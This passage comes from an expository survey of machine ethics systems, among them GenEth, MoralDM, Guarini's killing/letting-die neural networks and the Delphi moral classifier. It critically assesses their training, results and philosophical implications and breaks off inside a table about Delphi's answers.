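One of these two cases bears on whether the learned rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm carries more weight than doing good, as Anderson and colleagues say it does. A rule that treats the two duties alike fits the same four examples. It assigns one point for some harm or some lost benefit and two for a severe harm or a large loss, and a less than fully autonomous refusal is challenged if the total is at least two. This rule differs from the learned one only when there is some harm and no lost benefit,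 so the support for Ross has to come from ethicists' judgment of that case, not from the training. Anderson and Anderson say the learned rule answers all 14 remaining cases correctly, so they had presumably considered this one.

### GenEth and its growing list of features

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties in advance. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) proposes that a machine should learn the features and duties too, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this. An ethicist enters a case, names its relevant features and says which of two actions is better. The program infers a duty to maximize a feature if the better action has more of it, and a duty to minimize the feature if the better action has less.

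If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. Assuming both verdicts are right, the ethicist must add to the list a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing feature. The program thus routinely checks verdicts for Hare's universalizability, and the ethicist decides which differences are relevant.

GenEth's example domain is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist names three features (preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy) and says that the car should not take over. The two options differ only in autonomy, so the differences between them are recorded as (0, 0, 2), and the reverse case is (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with a rule that sets the minimum difference for each feature at −2,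 which makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the minimums until the reverse case no longer meets them. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough.

In the second case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. This case is coded as (0, 2, −2). The first rule does not cover it, so the program now needs two clauses. An action is preferable if its differences in lane-keeping and autonomy are both at least −1, or if its difference in lane-keeping is at least 1. A third case, about a driver speeding to hospital, adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

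Six cases produced a rule with five clauses. Informally, the car should keep to its lane, avoid collisions and harm, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car would hold the lane if it took over, then taking over is preferable under the lane clause but leaving her in control is preferable under the harm clause. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other, a fault that Truth-Teller's rule for comparing reasons also had. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule, but that works only if someone thinks of a situation like this one before the car encounters it.

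Anderson and Anderson argue that a machine needs a rule because it may be impossible to list every pair of actions with its verdict. This is nearly the reverse of McLaren's argument for defining principles by their past applications. Someone still has to interpret the words in the rule. GenEth does still let a user trace each clause of its rule to the cases behind it.

### The panel's answers

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and comparing their answers with the program's. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

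One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent, which is still far better than guessing between two actions. But Anderson and Anderson also chose the questions, and took 17 of them from the training cases. Only the other 11 test how well the program generalizes, because GenEth was bound to reproduce the training verdicts. The 17 show whether other ethicists share those verdicts.

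The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. This is awkward for the earlier project, which chose biomedical dilemmas partly because ethicists agreed about them more than about other areas of applied ethics. Anderson and Anderson expect rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but the result would then be weaker evidence about cases that nobody has prepared this way.

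### MoralDM and protected values

MoralDM, built at Northwestern University, is designed to reproduce the decisions ordinary people make, so its answer counts as correct if it matches the one most participants in a psychology experiment gave. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues wanted to model protected values, which people refuse to trade away whatever the consequences.

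In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended to leave the convoy alone. MoralDM scores the diversion at 900 and inaction at −900, and without a protected value it would choose the higher score. When a protected value is at stake, here the value of life, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers. It treats the two scores as close and prefers the option that does not violate the value. (The published formula does not quite produce this result. It counts two scores as close if they differ by no more than *k* times the larger, and even with *k* at its maximum of 1, a difference of 1,800 is more than 900.)

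A second part of the program works by analogy. It compares the new story with every solved one, using software based on Gentner's structure-mapping theory, and discards any that are too dissimilar or whose scores are related differently. It then makes the choice that most of the remaining stories support. For the convoy, it can use a story about a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year. Moving the money elsewhere would save 200, but the 50 would die. The solution was to leave the money where it was, so the program leaves the convoy alone too. If the analogies and the hand-written rules disagree, the program follows the rules.

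MoralDM matched the participants on all eight dilemmas in one experiment and on 11 of 12 in another. In the second, the rules alone got eight right and the analogies alone got 11. For example, the rules did not cover the possibility that Israelis might regard land as sacred, but the analogical part could draw on stories such as one about protecting a nature reserve. In a third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues varied the number of stored cases from one to seven. As the number grew, analogy produced more correct answers, mainly because the program left fewer dilemmas unanswered. Wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

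### Single cases against merged ones

Comparing a new story with every old one would take too long with a large memory, and it is an implausible account of how people think. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, therefore tested whether MoralDM would do better with generalizations than with single cases.

Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas, grouped in pairs that are easy to confuse. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests. Most people think it acceptable to throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, but not to throw a guest onto the bomb. The numbers and most of the details are the same, but the death on the patio is a side effect, whereas the guest thrown onto the bomb is the means of saving the others. Philosophers call this distinction the principle of double effect. Blass and Forbus left out their other dilemmas because the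 correct answer to all of them was "do nothing", so a program could score well by chance. MoralDM's earlier results may be inflated for the same reason, if the omitted dilemmas include the ones used to test it.

The program generalizes by merging cases that are similar enough and recording how often each fact occurs. Suppose it merges one acceptable case about a bomb with two about trolleys. If the death was a side effect in all three, that fact has a frequency of 1, while the bomb has a frequency of one third. The program ignores facts whose frequency is below a set cutoff, so surface details gradually drop out.

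Blass and Forbus tested the program on each dilemma with every possible selection of the other seven as stored cases. Merging made no difference with one to four stored cases. With five to seven, merged cases did better than single cases or a mixture of both, and as well as an exhaustive search through all the single cases. The program needed a second search 25 per cent of the time with merged cases and 35 per cent with single ones.

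Blass and Forbus call these results preliminary. The more than one thousand trials all used the same eight dilemmas. The program rejected any analogy that implied something known to be false of the new case, so by design it gave either the right answer or none. The experiment therefore measured how often each method found a usable match, but not how often it would mislead someone.

They also say that their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. This is true only in a narrow sense, because hand-written rules had already classified each harm as a means or a side effect, and each solved case came with a formal justification that included this fact. The program usefully learned to ignore details such as whether a case involved a bomb or a trolley, but it did not have to discover that using someone as a means might matter.

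### An agent that stores its own episodes

The Casuist BDI-Agent adds a case memory to an agent that acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) illustrate it with a program that sells goods in a shop. If the program has stored a similar sale that it rated ethical, it repeats that action. Otherwise it chooses another action that serves its goals and stores the result.

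The customer supplies the rating. If the seller hides an item's defects, the customer might report average pleasure (0.6) for an average time (0.6) and high displeasure (0.8) for a short time (0.4). The program multiplies each amount by its duration and subtracts the displeasure from the pleasure, which gives 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. Any score from 0 up to 0.2 counts as "full unethical", so the program avoids this trick in future. But an honest sale that gave average pleasure for an average time and no displeasure would score 0.36, which counts as "unethical". The method is also less casuist than its name suggests, because it bases its verdicts on a calculation of pleasure instead of on cases that people have judged.

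### Rules, merged cases and episodes

| Program | What it keeps | How it decides a new case |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | a rule made of clauses | checks the scores against the rule |
| MoralDM, as Blass and Forbus extended it | merged cases | aligns the new case with the closest merged case |
| Casuist BDI-Agent | episodes with ratings | repeats an action that it rated ethical |

The practical advantage of a readable rule is that people can criticize it before anyone relies on it. For example, anyone can find the fault involving the swerving driver by reading GenEth's five clauses. A merged case behaves like a rule, and a person can inspect its facts, but its effect depends on which new cases the program matches to it. An episode preserves every recorded detail of one event without indicating which details mattered.

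The clauses also exclude holism. Each sets only minimums, so a better score on a duty can never make an action less preferable. Every duty is therefore a contributory standard. A particularist will not be impressed that a short rule covers 18 cases in which no feature can switch from counting for an action to counting against it. An ethicist could represent such a reversal in GenEth only by splitting the feature in two, as a coder would have to for the reason model.

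### Moral content in the scores

The most serious objection to MedEthEx is that its designers made most of the moral judgments before the learning began. The religious patient and the man who denied his cancer both refused treatment because of a belief that their doctors may have thought false. MedEthEx reaches opposite verdicts because someone scored the first refusal as fully autonomous and the second as not fully autonomous. Many people would agree with those scores, but the rule does not explain why religious conviction differs from self-deception, which is the hard question.

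The size of the scores also matters. Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming partly because fixed weights for the duties could not reproduce the verdicts. Two of their training cases confirm this, because no positive weights for avoiding harm (*h*), beneficence (*b*) and autonomy (*a*) produce both verdicts. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be more than 4/3 of *h* + *b*. Challenging the cancer patient requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *h* + *b*.

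But this happens because a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one. Suppose instead that a doubtful refusal counts 3, a fully autonomous one 13, each level of preventable harm 4 and each level of lost benefit 2. If the health worker tries again whenever harm and lost benefit add up to more than the refusal, the verdicts match the learned rule's in all 18 cases. The relation between the duties therefore looked complicated partly because of the scale.

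Anderson and Anderson concede that they assumed a particular set of duties and a narrow range of scores. They reply that a program could start with a commitment to at least one duty, which they regard as no more than a commitment to ethics, and add duties and score levels only when ethicists' verdicts require them. They accept that this depends on some agreement among ethicists. Where there is none, they think that the method will at least show what the disagreement is about and that machines should probably not act.

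GenEth carries out much of this plan and partly answers the objection. Its features need not come from a list that a programmer drew up in advance, and a clash between verdicts can reveal a missing feature. But an ethicist still names every feature and judges its degree, so the moral content comes from the ethicist instead of the designer. The program also has no test for whether a new feature is morally relevant, so an ethicist who wanted to keep two inconsistent verdicts could do so by adding "the patient is rich" to one of the cases.

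## Small neural networks trained to classify killing and letting die

MedEthEx and GenEth could only learn rules in which each duty always counts in the same direction. A neural network with a middle layer has no such restriction, as the colour-drug example showed, so it is a fairer test of Dancy's suggestion that people could learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, ran this test in a series of papers from 2006 to 2013. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he explains that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics, while other researchers wanted to give robots ethical sensitivity. His networks are tiny and classify only cases in which one person kills another or lets them die.

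### How the network reads a case

The best-documented version, the Moral Case Classifier, is a simple recurrent network, a design for inputs that arrive in sequence. It receives a case one phrase at a time, so it needs some way to keep track of the earlier phrases. Extra "context" units do this by storing a copy of the middle layer's numbers from the previous step:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*Wx*(*t*) + *Uh*(*t* − 1))

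*x*(*t*) is the code for the current phrase, *h*(*t*) is the new state of the middle layer, and *h*(*t* − 1) is the copy in the context units. *W* and *U* are adjustable weights, and *f* maps each total into a fixed range. A final set of weights turns *h*(*t*) into one output, which should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

The network has eight input units, 24 middle units, 24 context units and one output unit. Its vocabulary consists of two people (Jack and Jill), two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The phrases always come in the same order: agent, act, victim, any motives, then any consequences. The table shows how the network might receive the case "Jill kills Jack in self-defence; many innocent lives are saved", using codes invented for this example.

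| Phrase | Code | Target, straight training | Target, subcase training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 10000001 | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 01000010 | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 10000010 | 0 | 0 |
| in self-defence | 00110000 | 0 | 1 |
| many innocent lives are saved | 00001100 | 1 | 1 |

The code for "kills" contains nothing about death. Whatever the network learns about killing comes from the verdicts on cases that include this code.

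The last two columns show two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the case is complete. In subcase training, the network must also classify the shorter cases it meets along the way. Guarini found that some networks that failed to learn with straight training succeeded with subcases, and when both methods worked, subcase training was always faster. Elman (1993) had reported a similar effect in *Learning and development in neural networks*, where some networks learned only when made to "start small" and grow in capacity later. Guarini's result may also have a simpler explanation. A case with one motive and two consequences can supply three verdicts under subcase training but only one under straight training, so the network has more to learn from.

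### Results on new cases

Guarini's first experiment appeared in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). According to Wallach, Guarini trained a network on 22 cases and then tested it on another 38. One training case, in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, counts as permissible, while another, in which he kills her and makes a lot of money, does not. Wallach says the network was "relatively good" at classifying the new cases but gives no percentage.

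The errors that Wallach describes came from unbalanced training sets. Guarini usually included each case twice, with Jack and Jill in opposite roles. Without these matching pairs, the network could become biased towards one sex. If Jack does the killing in the permissible training cases and Jill does it in the impermissible ones, the killer's name predicts the verdict as well as the motive does. Hare's principle of universalizability rules out judging an act by who did it, but the training procedure has no such rule, so the network ignored names only if someone had chosen examples in which names did not predict the verdict. Wallach thought it an open question whether larger training sets would remove such biases.

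By 2013 Guarini was using 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Every training case included a motive or a consequence, but some test cases had neither. He mainly discusses results for particular groups of cases and does not give an overall score for the test set.

The most important group comes from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up in hospital and find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist who needs your kidneys to stay alive. If you disconnect yourself, he will die. Thomson thought you may do so, and argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people accept the first verdict but reject the second, because they think disconnecting yourself allows someone to die while abortion kills. Guarini, who took no side on abortion, trained the network to make the same distinction:

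| Case with "freedom from imposed burden" | Training cases | Test cases | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person kills the other | 4 | 33 | impermissible in all |
| One person allows the other to die | 4 | 33 | permissible in all |

The network thus extended the distinction to 66 new cases without exception. It also classed "Jack kills Jill", given without a motive or consequence, as impermissible, although Guarini had never trained it directly on such cases.

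This is generalization, because the network had not stored verdicts for these combinations. But the new cases only rearranged phrases from the training cases, and none tested the network's response to a new kind of motive or harm. Success on the training cases alone would mean little, because the network has 216 weights (8 × 24 + 24) even without the context units, nearly four for every training case.

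### An impermissible case among the permissible ones

After the network has read a case, the 24 numbers in its middle layer give the case a position in a 24-dimensional similarity space. Guarini examined this space with principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the cases vary most along the first, second most along the second, and so on. To show 14 of the new axes at once, he drew each case as a cone whose position, height, width, direction and colours each represented one or more of them.

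All the permissible cases lie on one side of zero on the first axis and all the impermissible ones on the other. Guarini never told the network which cases were alike, and it developed the similarity space as a by-product of learning the verdicts. He suggests that something comparable may happen in children, who recognize similarities that nobody has explained to them in detail.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini meant this to model abortion after rape in a very difficult pregnancy. The network classed the case as impermissible, as he had trained it to do, but by one measure the case was unexpectedly closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

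The measure was Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how spread out a group is. For a case *x*, a group with mean *μ* and a matrix *S* that records how its members vary,

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*))

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the impermissible ones have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary distance, a case at 6 is 6 from the permissible mean and 4 from the impermissible mean, so it is nearer to the impermissible one. Its Mahalanobis distances are 2 from the permissible group and 4 from the impermissible group, so by this measure it is more like the permissible cases.

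Guarini explains the mismatch by the network's two stages. The weights into the middle layer determine where a case lies, and he thinks freedom from a burden outweighs killing there. The weights into the output determine the verdict, and at that stage killing outweighs freedom from a burden. He uses this to explain how someone can condemn abortion after rape and still feel the force of the comparison with the violinist.

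It is an attractive model of being torn between two verdicts, but it depends on the measure of similarity. In the one-dimensional example, the case counts as more like the permissible group only because that group is more spread out. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result, and says he knows of no research on which measure best fits people's judgments of moral similarity.

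### Separate features or an indivisible whole

Guarini then asked what killing and freedom contribute to such a case. One possibility is that killing counts against the act and freedom counts for it. Another, which he calls ultra-holism, is that neither counts separately, and "killing to gain freedom" counts against the act as a whole.

He tested the features separately. The network classed killing alone as impermissible. To test freedom from imposed burden alone, he replaced the act with a code the network had never seen, so that the input was in effect "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classed this as permissible. The results suggest that killing moves a case towards impermissible and freedom from imposed burden moves it towards permissible, but the unfamiliar code may not be neutral. The network has 18 phrases and only eight input units, so some phrases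 must share units, and a new code may partly resemble "kills" or "allows to die".

The layout of the similarity space is further evidence that combinations of features do not act as indivisible wholes. If they did, there would be no reason to expect individual features to have such regular effects. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally move a case towards the impermissible end of the first axis, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering generally move it the other way. Other axes show similar patterns. Among permissible cases, for instance, those with either freedom from a burden or many innocent lives saved score high on the fifth axis, and those with both score higher still.

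Guarini concludes that contributory standards describe the network well. He uses the term in a weak sense, in which a feature always pushes in the same direction but how strongly it pushes can vary. For example, planning may make a killing worse when bank robbers plan to shoot the tellers, but less bad in a war of self-defence, where careful planning may keep it within the laws of war. Killing still counts against the act in both cases. This view allows more variation than the kitchen-scales model, in which weights are fixed, but it does not allow reasons to change direction.

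The argument refutes ultra-holism, at least for this network, but Dancy does not hold that view. He also does not hold what he calls extreme holism, in which a feature has no direction outside a particular context. Guarini objects to extreme holism because a learner who carried nothing over from one case to another would be a "massive lookup table", unable to judge anything new.

Guarini relies on examples to argue against Dancy's own moderate holism, which allows default reasons. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people trapped inside can escape only by killing him. In a second version they need only wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. The killing seems morally more like the wounding than like the request. If the need to save everyone had cancelled the reason against killing, nothing would count against the act, and it should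 resemble the request. Guarini therefore argues that the reason against killing still counts, even if saving everyone matters more. Dancy says that a default reason needs explaining only when it fails to operate in its usual way, but Guarini found that colleagues wanted an explanation of why killing still counted. This is a good objection to Dancy's test, but it shows less about holism, since moderate holism requires only that some reasons change direction in some cases, and killing may not do so here.

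There is a more basic difficulty with using the network against Dancy. Suppose killing has a fixed weight of −3, allowing to die −1, making money −1, freedom from a burden +2 and saving innocent lives +4. If a positive total means "permissible", these made-up weights reproduce six of the verdicts described above:

| Case | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved | +1 | permissible |
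| Jack kills Jill; Jack makes a lot of money | −4 | impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack; freedom from a burden | −1 | impermissible |
| Jill allows Jack to die; freedom from a burden | +1 | permissible |
| Jack kills Jill | −3 | impermissible |
| Jill _____ Jack; freedom from a burden | +2 | permissible |

All of these verdicts can be produced without any feature counting for an act in one case and against it in another. A network trained on such examples will therefore probably appear to follow contributory standards, whether or not morality has them. A stronger test would include features that reverse. For example, enjoyment could count in an act's favour except when someone enjoys cruelty. The network's similarity space might then be very different.

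### Contrast cases and changes of mind

People also revise their moral verdicts, often by considering a contrast case, which differs from another case in one feature but receives the opposite verdict. Suppose Ann thinks that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist but that abortion after rape is wrong, and she accepts that the only important difference is that disconnecting lets someone die while abortion kills. When a friend asks whether that difference can matter so much, Ann imagines Jill taking revenge on Jack, first by killing him and then by letting him die when she could easily save him. If the second seems just as bad as the first, Ann has a reason to revise one of her original verdicts. She might decide that the abortion is permissible or that you have to stay connected to the violinist.

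A network that only classifies cannot reclassify a case in this way by itself. It produces one verdict at a time and has no step for comparing two verdicts and finding what justifies the difference. Training doesn't help, because it adjusts the weights only when an output differs from its target, and the network's verdicts on the violinist and the abortion both match theirs. Someone else has to reclassify one of the cases by deciding that its target is wrong.

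In his 2006 paper, Guarini similarly concluded that nontrivial classification might be possible without moral principles but that reclassification was "more problematic". According to Wallach, the network could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts.

In 2013 Guarini suggested that a second process might use the similarity space to detect that the abortion-type case lies near the permissible cases, although the network classifies it as impermissible, and mark it for review. He adds that this could help explain the direction of the argument. Someone whose similarity space is like the network's might reason from the permissible violinist case to the permissibility of the abortion, instead of deciding that the violinist case must be impermissible too. The second process would also need some way to tell a verdict that deserves revision from a mistake in the similarity space,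 since the two would look the same.

New concepts can change verdicts too. Someone who knows only that rape and slavery are wrong may see little in common between them. After learning what autonomy is, that person may see both as grave violations of it. Guarini's network could acquire the concept only by further training on cases that mention it. He doubts that retraining on every old case realistically models people, who can suddenly see a whole group of cases differently.

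Researchers have since used contrasting cases to test much larger classifiers. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) found that changing as few as three to five words so that the verdict should reverse cut accuracy from 99.8 per cent to as low as 51 per cent. People still had to supply the correct verdicts in that study.

### Standards short enough to state

Guarini's second argument against Dancy is that people need principles to challenge and revise their verdicts, even if they can classify cases without stating any. Those principles must be surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for a person to use in conscious reasoning.

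The idea has roots in Guarini (2003), *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, which criticizes a different kind of network designed by the philosopher Paul Thagard. Each unit in Thagard's network stands for a belief or goal, such as "capital punishment is a deterrent". Beliefs strengthen those they fit with and weaken those they conflict with, and the network updates them repeatedly until it settles on a set to accept. Guarini objected that nobody can work out in their head how well thousands of beliefs fit together. He added that even if a network in someone's brain had unconsciously found the best set, that person could not use this fact to persuade others that the set was better than another.

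The same objection applies to a trained classifier. If Ann defends her verdict on abortion only with a list of 24 numbers, her friend has nothing to dispute, but if she says "killing is much worse than letting die", the friend can look for a counterexample. Guarini thinks people who argue by analogy use surveyable contributory standards in this way.

How short a standard must be depends on human minds. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* gives a principle as long as 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes as a clear example of one that is too long, and suggests that even one volume is probably too much. A computer might still make good use of such a principle. Guarini estimates that the more than 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. His point is that people could not cite a principle that long to each other as a reason.

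He does not require a standard to list everything that affects how much it counts. People can use "killing counts against an act" without knowing all the circumstances that make a killing more or less bad. But they need a manageable list of any circumstances in which killing would not count against the act at all. Otherwise the standard would mean only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't.

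Guarini also answers Dancy's objection that nobody can test a feature in isolation from everything else relevant. He agrees that the traditional test makes no sense, but proposes removing only the other reasons for and against the act, while keeping the conditions that allow the feature to count. To test a promise, for example, we would set aside any lives at stake but still assume that the person can keep it. Guarini acknowledges that this works only if none of the other reasons is also one of those conditions. Dancy could reply that they often are, since the fact that a promise was to help a murderer counts against keeping it and may also stop it from binding.

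### The particularist reply

A particularist can accept Guarini's description of the network but deny that the network uses any standards. In the same way, a planet's orbit fits an equation without the planet containing the equation or calculating anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly explains that, for particularists, the features of the particular case determine the verdict, even if a principle such as "killing is wrong except in self-defence" also gives the right one.

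Guarini answers that a standard can be implicit in a network's weights without being written as a sentence anywhere in it. This is reasonable, but a good description of where the cases lie isn't enough to support it. If "freedom counts in favour" is part of how the network works, altering the middle-layer activity that corresponds to freedom should shift its classifications of many cases in a predictable way. Finding such a shift would be better evidence that the network uses the standard.

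Even then, Dancy could say that the network had no standards when its training began, and that the standard summarizes what it learned from cases. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that learners must start with principles, but it is weaker against the pattern objection, which does not assume this.

The argument about revision is harder for particularists to answer, although they can deny that a useful reason has to be general. Ann's friend could describe the violinist and ask her to look again at the abortion. If Ann replies that killing makes the difference, she can mean that it makes a difference *here*. The revenge cases then prove little, because a feature unimportant in one pair of cases may matter in another. But this protects Ann's verdict only by making it very hard to criticize. Guarini's view better explains why people find contrast cases persuasive, though holists may be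 right that such cases sometimes persuade people too easily.

Guarini leaves room for a position between generalism and particularism. People might be unable to learn moral cases unless features had strong tendencies to count in particular directions, yet the exceptions to those tendencies might be too numerous to list. Learning would then require generality, as generalists hold, but nobody could state that generality in full, as particularists hold. Guarini does not claim that this describes human morality, and he says there is no reason to think it describes his network.

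### What the network receives ready-made

Guarini admits that a network of 57 units is not a realistic model of a brain. Its vocabulary is also far too small to show whether moral standards are generally surveyable. If a case could include any combination of the six motives and eight consequences, there would be 65,536 possible cases (4 × 2¹⁴), including absurd ones. A summary of how 18 phrases affect the verdict is bound to be fairly short. Dancy and his critics disagree about ordinary moral life, which might require a much longer summary.

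Guarini also chose the verdicts, so the network's agreement with them is no evidence that abortion after rape is wrong. This matters little for his purpose, since he was studying how a network represents a set of verdicts, but it would matter much more in a machine that acted on those verdicts.

Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee, who designed the Casuist BDI-Agent, had a more practical aim in *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent* (2009). Such an agent has to work out for itself what is happening and which facts matter, because it cannot rely on a philosopher to describe each situation in a few well-chosen phrases.

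In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs criticizes the field for building logical and neural-network systems, including Guarini's, that assume the morally relevant details of a situation are already available. A system that judged every described case correctly could therefore still act wrongly if its description of a situation was mistaken or incomplete.

Briggs illustrates the problem with a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of drink cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. The robot refuses when told to knock down such a tower. But if the operator steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, it drives into the cans, because nobody has programmed it to infer what will happen. The programmers can add that inference, but the tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Trying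 to anticipate everything could leave the robot unable to act in time. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without checking them all.

The operator can also lie, saying that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, or that the tower's owner has just given it to him. A robot that acts on the lie will destroy the tower. But if the robot rejects its operator's claims after one improper command, it becomes useless to someone who honestly forgot which tower was which. To avoid both failures, it has to work out what the operator knows and intends, which is much harder than applying the rule.

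Briggs notes that Guarini was studying moral judgment on its own and not trying to control a robot, so the criticism doesn't imply that his experiment failed. Still, the phrase "in self-defence" gives the network an answer that a jury might take days to reach, because the jurors would have to decide whether Jack really threatened Jill, whether she believed he did, and whether she could have escaped.

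## Text classifiers trained on many people's moral judgments

By 2013 Guarini was training his network on 59 cases, all combinations of 18 phrases he had chosen. Around 2020 other researchers began to train networks on moral judgments in ordinary English, which they could collect from the public in large numbers. The best known, Delphi, learned from 1.39 million training examples. Nobody had to code its cases as factors, so it could respond to any detail in a written description.

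### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. It covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a character describes something they did, and a label records one of two verdicts on it. Some descriptions are a sentence or two written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Others come from Reddit and are up to six paragraphs long.

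Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models of 2020 had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict these verdicts. The dataset deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases people most want help with, such as Arras's newborn with anencephaly.

### How one judgment became several training examples

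In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined part of ETHICS with other existing datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, and trained Delphi on it.

| Source | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | online posts, some of them offensive | 28,242 |
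| ETHICS | short commonsense cases | 20,948 |

A further 28,296 examples compare two situations, which brings the total to about 1.67 million.

For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations from places such as the advice column Dear Abby. One rule is that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues split such rules into an action and a judgment, and then rephrased them in several ways. The blender rule could give examples like these:

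| Input | Class label | Text label |
|---|---|---|
| running the blender at 5am | negative | it's rude |
| is it OK to run the blender at 5am? | negative | it's rude |
| it's rude to run the blender at 5am | agree | yes, it's rude |
| it's okay to run the blender at 5am | disagree | no, it's rude |

Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules, so each rule supplied about five examples on average. The 1.7 million examples are therefore phrasings of a much smaller number of separate moral judgments.

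Delphi's output has the same two parts as the labels, a class and a short text. For an action, the class can be positive, negative or discretionary, meaning up to the person. Jiang and colleagues started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that other researchers had trained further on common-sense questions. This model had already learned from a great deal of text about death, and presumably from some about blenders and sleeping neighbours, whereas the code for "kills" in Guarini's network contained no information about death.

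### Results on held-out cases

People usually quote a figure of 92.8 per cent for Delphi, on examples that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's text answers was plausible, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.2 per cent of its answers about actions and 94.3 per cent of its answers to yes-or-no statements, and 92.8 is the average of the two.

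Delphi's class labels for actions matched the crowd's 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent for a program that always chose the most common class. When Jiang and colleagues merged the positive and discretionary classes, Delphi's score rose to 93.5 per cent, so about two thirds of its mistakes were confusions between good acts and optional ones. These mistakes are forgivable, since it is not obvious whether eating an apple, for example, is good or just permissible.

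GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2 per cent without any examples and 82.8 per cent with 30. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, adds a score of 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without examples. These scores are now out of date, and the comparison was never quite fair, because Delphi had learned how this particular crowd labelled cases and the other models had been given few of its labels or none.

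In the journal version, Delphi's accuracy was already 86.9 per cent when it was trained on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, or about 1,400, compared with 93.2 per cent when it was trained on all of them. Much of what Delphi needed to classify the cases must therefore have been in the language model before it was trained on the Norm Bank.

The kind of example mattered too. Training only on bare situations such as "speaking" gave 87.1 per cent, while a set one seventh as large that also included detailed situations such as "speaking loudly in a library" gave 89.7 per cent.

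### Details that change the verdict

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations, starting from simple actions and adding or changing details. Delphi got 88.7 per cent of these right, against 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6 per cent with 30. When an added detail moved people's judgment of an act up or down, Delphi's moved in the same direction every time. Agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when the size of the change had to match as well.

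Delphi's answer to "killing a bear" was that it is wrong. Killing a bear to save a child was okay, but killing one to please a child was wrong. These answers are sensible, though a network could produce them by giving "save a child" a large fixed weight. Four answers about ignoring a phone call are more revealing:

| Whose call | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| my boss's | wrong | ok |
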